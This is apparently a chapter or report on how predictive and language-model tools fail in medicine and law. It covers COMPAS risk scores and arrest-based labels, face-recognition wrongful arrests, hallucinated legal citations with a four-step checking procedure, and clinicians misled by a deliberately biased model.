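Two later studies on images did not repeat Omar and colleagues' tests, so they don't show whether newer models accept fewer invented details. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), written by Neuro-VL's developers, reports that the model, trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies, resisted misleading clinical assumptions more reliably than leading models from OpenAI and Google. *Med-R2* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 medical vision-language models on a benchmark that included misleading cues and found that performance declined along four successive stages of clinical work.

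A false statement in the prompt is easier to test for than false text in the training data, which can teach a model errors that its users cannot see. Either can lead to a hallucination. So can asking the model for supporting sources, which is how invented court decisions end up in legal documents.

### Changing details that should not matter

A model can also go wrong when every statement it receives is true. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typing errors and extra spaces, made the language more hesitant or dramatic, and changed or removed references to the patient's gender. They tested four models, including GPT-4 and a smaller medical model. The altered messages made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition at home,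 and the effects differed between men and women.

Such errors could do the most harm to patients who are anxious or who write in a second language. Some changes in the study may be medically relevant, though. Hesitant wording might mean that a patient is unsure about a symptom, and a doctor could reasonably ask more questions. An extra space has no medical meaning, so if adding one changes the recommendation, that is clearer evidence of a fault.

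In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise familiar answers instead of reasoning from the case. They replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A clinician checked whether each altered question still made sense, and they kept the 68 that did. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should choose "None of the other answers" because the diagnosis was no longer listed, while one that matched the question to a familiar phrase would probably choose another option.

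Accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 (six fewer correct answers out of 68), 16 for o3-mini and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. The drops for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also larger than o3-mini's. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini work through a problem at length before answering, which may explain why their accuracy fell least.

The altered questions are also harder, because to choose "None of the other answers" a model has to reject every alternative, whereas on the original question it only has to find the best option. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, and having them take both versions would show how much of the fall in scores comes from the format. Both this study and the one on patients' messages used models that companies have since replaced, and neither appears to have a published repeat on the leading models of 2026. A hospital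 considering one of those newer models can run both tests itself with only a set of cases with known answers and a clinician to check the changes.

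## Judging predictive tools used by courts and police

Courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and police forces search databases for faces that resemble a suspect's. Researchers have also built models that predict how a court will rule. Anyone judging such a tool needs to know what its label records, which cues it uses and who can check it.

### Arrest as a label for crime

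COMPAS is the best-known risk score in the United States. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that it had assessed more than a million people since its development in 1998. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail, and receive scores from 1 to 10.

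COMPAS is a statistical questionnaire from the 1990s, not a deep network. Its formula is secret, and *Psychological AI* points out that outsiders don't know whether it simply adds up weighted answers. It is still relevant here because its main problems come from the label it predicts and from its secrecy, and a deep network trained on the same records and kept equally secret would have both problems.

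Nobody has a record of every crime, so developers use arrests instead. In a 2009 study, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for an offence that required fingerprints and prosecutors filed a charge. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the US news organisation ProPublica, similarly counted people as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years.

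In a hypothetical example, courts release 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 in each commit another crime. Police catch 60% of these reoffenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 30% in the other, so the records show 120 re-arrests in the first and 60 in the second. An accurate model of re-arrest would give the first group an average risk of 12% and the second 6%, although both reoffended at the same rate. Testing the model against later arrests would confirm both figures.

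Past arrests distort the inputs too. At those rates, three past arrests suggest about five offences in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and about ten in the other. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses this kind of comparison to show how extra information can do harm. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed area has probably offended less but is more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood as an input therefore improves a model's predictions of arrests but may worsen its predictions of crime.

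They derive a condition for leaving an input out. Let Y be reoffending, Y′ re-arrest, Z the level of policing where someone lives and X the other inputs. If the prediction changes linearly with Z, dropping Z gives predictions of Y that are at least as good whenever

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

This means that, among people who are alike in X, heavier policing goes with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. A developer can calculate the relationship between policing and arrests from the records. The relationship between policing and crime involves crimes that nobody recorded, so its sign has to come from an argument about how police and offenders behave. In simulated data, dropping the neighbourhood helped only when the neighbourhood had a weak effect on behaviour.

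Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure the distortion in four scores already in use. They recalculated the scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored higher than White people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrest record, by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range. The researchers then used national surveys of crime victims and drug users to estimate how many offences had not led to arrest, and distributed simulated offences among the same people. When they compared people with similar estimated offending instead of similar arrest records, the gap was 4.5% to 11.0%. This second figure depends on applying national arrest rates to one Texas county and on how the researchers distributed the missing crimes, so it is best read as an estimate of how much a comparison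 based on arrests could hide.

One common response is to predict only violent crime, where police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states. Arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for White offenders than for Black offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in areas where more of the offenders were Black. For murder and rape, the rates were similar after accounting for state. Arrest data can therefore overstate a group's offending for some crimes and understate it for others, so no single correction for race would make arrest an accurate label for offending.

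### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of re-arrest. These are its counts for Black and White defendants, with percentages calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
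|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored medium or high, among those not re-arrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, among those re-arrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Re-arrested, among those scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe and other critics disputed this, relying on comparisons like the one in the last row. They argued that a fair score should mean roughly the same risk of re-arrest whatever the defendant's race.

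The two sides were measuring different things, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) gives an equation that connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that police re-arrest, FPR and FNR are the error rates in the second and third rows, and PPV is the percentage in the last row. If COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% for both groups, its false-positive rate would still be 43% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, because the groups' re-arrest rates differ. An imperfect score can't equalise all three measures when the underlying rates differ, so a court has to decide which kind of equality matters for the decision it is making. For detention before trial, there is a strong case for giving the false-positive rate a lot of weight, because it measures how often people who did not go on to offend are given a score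 that may lead to their detention.

The problem with the label remains whichever measure is chosen. Every number in the table is based on arrests, so a person who reoffended without getting caught is counted as not having reoffended. If police were more likely to catch Black reoffenders in Broward County, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and no one can tell from the data how much.

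### Two inputs instead of 137

COMPAS was also not especially accurate. ProPublica found that it scored 0.64 to 0.66 on a measure similar to AUC. Northpointe's own study had reported 0.68, below the 0.70 it cited as the usual sign of satisfactory accuracy.

Dressel and Farid (2018) found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that a simple linear model using only age and number of previous convictions did almost as well as COMPAS, which uses a long questionnaire. A version with seven inputs was right about 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. People recruited online, most with no legal training, did about as well as COMPAS after reading a short description of each defendant.

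The result about people has not held up generally. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) obtained nearly the same result on the original data, but statistical tools did better on three other datasets. When predicting violent re-arrest, which happened to 11% of defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time when told after each case whether they had been correct, and 60% when not told. Predicting that nobody would be re-arrested would also have scored 89%, so the researchers compared rankings as well. In one dataset with richer descriptions, the half of offenders whom people considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. The figure was 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for the researchers' own model. Judges rarely find out promptly whether their predictions were right, so the conditions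 without feedback are closer to their work.

The comparison with two inputs is more useful to a court choosing a tool. If a rule using only age and convictions predicts as well as COMPAS, the seller should have to show what the other questions add. The result doesn't prove that COMPAS relies only on those two inputs, because different rules can be equally accurate. A court could print the two-input rule on one page for a defendant to contest, which is one reason to prefer interpretable models. The shorter rule would still have the problem with the label, because convictions also begin with arrests.

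### What Eric Loomis could check

Eric Loomis could not make that comparison. Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years. Six of the 11 years were to be served in confinement.

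Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighted each factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. Bradley (2016) wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, such as the entry listing 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

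That would let him correct a miscounted arrest, but not find out how much the 12 arrests had raised his score or whether the formula adjusted for how heavily police patrolled the places where he had lived. An expert for the defence testified that the judge did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared Loomis with.

The court did limit how judges may use the score. It can't determine the length of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Bradley also required every report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

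- the company has kept the weights and calculations secret;
- the score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- some studies have questioned whether the score disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but a defendant still can't test the score. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which is hard to verify and raises the question of why the score was needed. Scores don't have to be secret. Zilka and colleagues could recalculate their four scores because the formulas were public, and this let them estimate how policing affected the scores.

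### Predicting judgments from text written afterwards

Models that predict court rulings have a much better label, because the ruling is public and is what the model is supposed to predict. Problems with these models usually come from the input.

*Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) drew on 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials and private life. Its model, an older method that weights words and phrases, used parts of each published judgment with the verdict removed. It correctly identified whether the court had found a violation in 79% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The section describing the facts was especially informative.

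But the court writes its account of the facts as part of the judgment. If judges have concluded that a prison cell was degrading, the judgment will probably describe its size, light and smell. If they have concluded that the complaint has no merit, it may pass over those details. A model can detect this difference and recover the outcome without predicting anything. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might tailor its account to the result. A lawyer deciding whether to bring a case has only the client's account and the documents that exist so far, so the 79% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model would serve that lawyer. The sepsis model had the same fault because its inputs could include a doctor's order for antibiotics.

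In *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% were really predicting court decisions. Classifying finished judgments is a different task, though it can still be useful, for example for organising an archive. A fair test of prediction would use documents from before the decision. The European court often publishes one such document, a summary of the facts and complaints, when it asks a government to respond to an application.

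Even early documents can contain misleading cues. The country being sued may be one, because violation rates differ between countries. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked legal experts to identify information that predicted outcomes but had no legal relevance. They then used adversarial training, described earlier for medical images, to discourage deep networks from relying on it. The resulting networks gave more importance to passages that experts had marked as relevant. This is encouraging, but the researchers measured importance with explanation methods, which can mislead. Removing such cues also doesn't solve problems caused by when the text was written.

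The timing problem remains with large language models. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario in the Era of Large Language Models* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024) restricted models to information available when an Indian court hears a case. The language models it tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell short of legal experts. Newer models may do better, but they are harder to test because their training data, which covers much of the internet, may include the judgment or news reports about it. Testers should therefore use cases decided after the model's training data ends.

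### How a face search produces false matches

Face recognition uses a deep network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until photographs of the same person get similar lists. The training labels, which record whether two photographs show the same person, are usually reliable. In a police search, software compares an image of the suspect, often from a security camera, with every photograph in a database and returns the most similar ones as candidates.

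Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in 100,000 comparisons. In a database of 10 million photographs, the expected number of false matches is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

The search returns about 100 innocent people, plus the culprit if he is in the database and the software finds him. The same software searching 10,000 photographs would produce a false match in about one search in ten, so an error rate means little without the size of the database. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more culprits. Some systems return a ranked list even when the best match is weak.

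Blurred images make face recognition errors more likely, and an average error rate can hide differences between groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many algorithms had false-match rates that differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The best algorithms have improved since, but a police force still needs error rates for its own software, database and image quality.

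### From candidate to arrest

A false match by facial recognition software leads to a wrongful arrest when officers treat a possible match as an identification. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. A search using a poor security-camera image had returned his old driving-licence photograph as only the ninth-best match. Police put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him even though she had seen the theft only on video.

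The line-up was not separate evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the person in the image and the contractor then had to choose the picture that most resembled that same person. The more convincing a false match is, the more likely a witness is to confirm it. Useful checks rely on evidence other than appearance, such as phone location, fingerprints or a confirmed alibi.

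Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023 when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face-recognition search had led police to her, and the victim had picked an old photograph of her from a line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In January 2025 the Washington Post, in *Arrested by AI*, counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches, and found 15 police departments that had arrested people without other evidence linking them to the crime. The number of wrongful arrests is unknown, because many police forces don't tell defendants that they used the software.

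In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to change its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone on a face-recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 bars police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause. These rules address how officers use a match, which a more accurate network would not fix.

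Rules in one place do not apply to police elsewhere. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition search and a witness's identification, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. The case had ended by July.

Defendants can challenge a facial recognition match only if they know about it and can see how police obtained it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court, unlike Wisconsin's court in the Loomis case, ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the software, including its error rates and the other candidates it had returned. With the full list of candidates, a defence lawyer can ask why police investigated one person and not the others.

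## Checking AI-written legal documents for false authorities

A lawyer supports each legal claim in a brief with an authority, usually an earlier court decision, a statute or a rule. Judges and opposing lawyers can't look up every authority, so they partly rely on the lawyer to have read each one. Language models now draft many briefs, and some of the authorities they supply do not exist or do not support the claim.

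### How a model invents a case

US case citations follow a fixed pattern of party names, volume, series of law reports, page, court and year. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". Every part looks right, and volume 995 of that series does have a decision at page 348. But the decision is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

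A language model writes a citation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token according to its probability given the text so far, so the probability of a whole citation x₁ … xₙ is

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model writes a citation by predicting probable text, without checking a list of decided cases. The format is easy to predict because it is the same in every citation. The training text may repeat a famous case's citation thousands of times, which makes the correct numbers far more probable than any others. For an obscure case, many volume and page numbers are about equally probable, and the model still writes one of them.

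Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, found that models did better on prominent cases and courts. In most of their tests, they had the models give the single most probable answer, so random word choice doesn't explain the errors. They also cite a proof that a model which gives every token some probability must sometimes hallucinate. A separate program could still look up each citation afterwards and remove those it can't find.

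### Why retrieval does not end the problem

Commercial legal research tools usually add retrieval. They search a database of real legal documents, put the most relevant passages into the prompt and have the model answer from them. This makes invented cases less likely, but the answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong document or the model misreads the text.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched the words "judge" and "Luther". LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and the claim held in a narrow sense, because the link led to a real case.

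In Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a competing tool, misreading was a larger problem than poor retrieval. One of its answers contained the false claim that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI. Poor retrieval contributed to 20% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations and 47% of those from Lexis+ AI.

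### Four kinds of false authority

| Error | Example | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT invented for a 2023 brief | The names, court and format all look normal |
| The quotation is false | Words about courts' power to "police themselves", attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* | The case is real and concerns that subject |
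| The case does not support the claim | *Robers v. United States*, cited for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided | The link works, and only reading the decision reveals the error |
| The law is no longer in force | *Arturo D.*, a California decision that Lexis+ AI presented as valid | The tool cited a real, later case, but that case had overruled *Arturo D.* |

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misrepresented cases probably make up a larger share of all errors than of those caught, because detecting them takes careful reading, while a court can discover an invented case with one search.

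### Hallucination rates in research tools

In 2024, Dahl and colleagues reported that models without access to a legal database hallucinated on 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of direct questions about randomly selected federal cases. Most such cases are obscure, and the questions covered details such as a decision's holding, so these rates do not measure how often models invent citations in briefs. Companies have since replaced all the models in the study.

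Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools in spring 2024 with 202 questions, which they had registered publicly in advance. The questions included bar exam problems, questions about recently changed law or points on which courts disagree, and questions based on false premises. Legal experts scored each answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused or gave no source for its key claims. Another expert, who had not seen the first scores, scored a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the first score on 85% of them.

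| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate largely because it left more questions without a complete answer.

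Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which left more room for mistakes. If errors were equally likely in every stretch of text, Lexis+ AI's 21% error rate would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. By this rough estimate, length explains nearly half of the gap between the two tools.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected to the first version of the study because it covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a limited set of practice guides. LawSites (2024) added that the researchers had cited an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations against Ask Practical Law AI, when he had been talking about AI-Assisted Research. The criticism was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. After the company granted access, the researchers found that AI-Assisted Research had the highest hallucination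 rate of the three tools. According to TaxProf Blog, the company says its internal tests show lower rates.

LexisNexis responded by narrowing its claim. It promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. The dispute is partly about definitions, since a tool can link only to real cases and still misstate what the courts decided. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions and don't present their figures as rates for everyday use.

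Other writers sometimes misreport the result. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper about false legal citations, says that the study found "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses", but those figures also include answers that misread real cases.

### Newer tests

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, is more favourable. It put 200 research questions from law firms to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, with ChatGPT at 80%. On a weighted score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which may have lost them points for missing details.

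These figures can't be compared with the 2024 ones to measure progress, because the questions and scoring differ and answers could earn partial credit. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores therefore come only from companies willing to release them, which do not include Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis.

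Liu and colleagues measured invented citations by giving 92 drafting tasks to eight models, then checking more than 8,000 citations. Each model had been the free default in ChatGPT at some point from late 2023 to late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

| Model | False citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 versions | about 25% |
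| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% |

The difference between the last two is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). One reason may be that newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so a lawyer has more to check. The figures are minimums because the study counted a real case cited for the wrong point as correct. The study doesn't cover models released after GPT-5.1.

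### What courts have caught

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the main public record, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It leaves out bare allegations and false citations that no court addressed, such as those that nobody checked or that a lawyer corrected before a judge noticed.

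The total is therefore not an error rate or a count of punishments. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Of the lawyers' entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Wider use of AI probably explains much of this increase, but judges and opponents have also learned to look for false authorities.

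Most entries don't identify the tool. The tools named include some sold to lawyers, such as Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used CoCounsel. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that work done with a specialist tool still needs checking.

Later cases repeat the pattern of the first famous one, *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the citations after learning of the problem.

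In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist (National Law Review, 2026). He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did a later draft brief. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 for the work of the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations. She objected to his repeated refusal to verify the AI's results, not to lawyers using AI for research and writing.

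### When opponents and judges miss the errors

Courts partly depend on opposing lawyers to find false citations, but those lawyers can miss them too. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a federal appeals court found two nonexistent cases and a false quotation in a brief. The lawyer denied using AI and said he had copied the cases from another brief, which he could not locate. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the court limited its response to an admonishment because the errors were unintentional and supported an undisputed point. The court added that the other side's failure to notice "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". This remark creates no formal duty to check an opponent's brief, but the fee award in *Flycatcher* gives lawyers a financial reason to do so.

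Some judges have also issued orders with false citations or quotations. In June 2025, a Georgia appeals court set aside an order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that apparently did not exist. The husband's lawyer seems to have drafted the order for the trial judge to sign. The next month, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other.

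False authorities in court documents can also end up in the databases that lawyers use to check citations. The judge in *Mata* attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* decision to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both imported the full text of the invented decision, with links to other invented cases, and took a few days to remove it.

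### A checking procedure

Whoever signs the document should first list every citation, quotation and statement of law in it, then take four steps:

1. **Find the case.** Look up the volume and page in a legal database, open the decision, and compare its name, court and date with the citation. A search result isn't enough, because it may be a later ruling that discusses the fake. Never ask the model that supplied the case to confirm it.
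2. **Find the quotation.** Search the decision for the exact words and check the page number. A model may have changed only one or two words.
3. **Confirm that the case supports the claim.** Read enough of the decision to know what the court decided. Make sure that the passage gives the court's own view, and not a party's argument, a dissent or a lower court's ruling that this court reversed.
4. **Confirm that the law is still in force.** Use a citator, a service such as Shepard's or KeyCite that lists how later courts have treated a decision. For a statute or rule, check the version in force on the relevant date.

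A citator can miss outdated law when a valid case repeats it. Lexis+ AI answered one abortion question by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that decision's description of *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The checker therefore also needs to look up the older cases that the cited passage depends on.

Statements without citations also need a supporting authority. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removed citations to cases that had a warning flag but left the text in place.

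Any correction has to go through all four steps again. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. Deleting a fake case but keeping the sentence it supported doesn't solve the problem either, and an Oregon court called doing so a cover-up.

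Not everyone can carry out the whole procedure, because citators usually require a subscription. The free database CourtListener is incomplete and doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. People representing themselves, the largest group in the US court record, are the least likely to have anything better.

### Automated checkers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could check for errors. They planted errors in excerpts from briefs filed before 2022 and added model-written summaries of cases, then gave several models search tools and up to 30 steps per excerpt. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 found about 84 but raised roughly 120 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, found about 63 and raised about 20 false alarms.

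GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented cases and 53% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack page numbers. The test didn't include overruled law. Some models flagged cases as fake because they were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of 132 correct citations missing from that database, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

Such a checker can help a lawyer find errors sooner, and the tests also turned up more than 10 citation mistakes that people had made in the original briefs. But GPT-5 would still miss about one error in six, so a person has to complete the four steps for the citations it approved as well as those it flagged. That person may trust the software's approval too much.

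### Why checking a sample is not enough

A busy lawyer might check ten citations out of 30 and assume that the rest are fine. If a share p of citations is false and errors are independent, the chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one false citation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2% and n = 30, this is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. The table also uses the rates Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

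| Share of citations that are false | 10 citations | 30 citations | 60 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 12% | 31% | 52% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 70% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 87% | 98% |

Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each with a 2% chance of being false, and the lawyer checks ten and finds nothing wrong. There is still a 33% chance that at least one of the other 20 is false. If the brief contains exactly one false citation, a random sample of ten will miss it two times out of three. Sampling works well for estimating the average error rate across many briefs, but a lawyer can be sanctioned for a single false citation.

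Sampling is more likely to expose a brief as bad as the one in *Flycatcher*, but even there a random check of five citations would have found only real cases about 25% of the time. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a model may invent several cases on an obscure point and none on a familiar one. A lawyer who finds one false citation should therefore check the others on that point first, then the rest of the document.

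## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Hospitals and courts often leave the final decision to a professional, who they hope will catch a model's mistakes. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The lawyers who filed invented citations without looking them up may have shown the same tendency.

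People can make the same mistake as a model without seeing its advice, so agreeing with a wrong model is not always automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians interviewed simulated patients with conditions that were hard to diagnose. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for those who couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experiments therefore need to show what people would have decided without the faulty advice.

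### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran such an experiment online and published it in JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

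According to The Hospitalist, each clinician first saw two cases without a model's predictions, then six with them. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biases was to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to also see saliency maps explaining the predictions.

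| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

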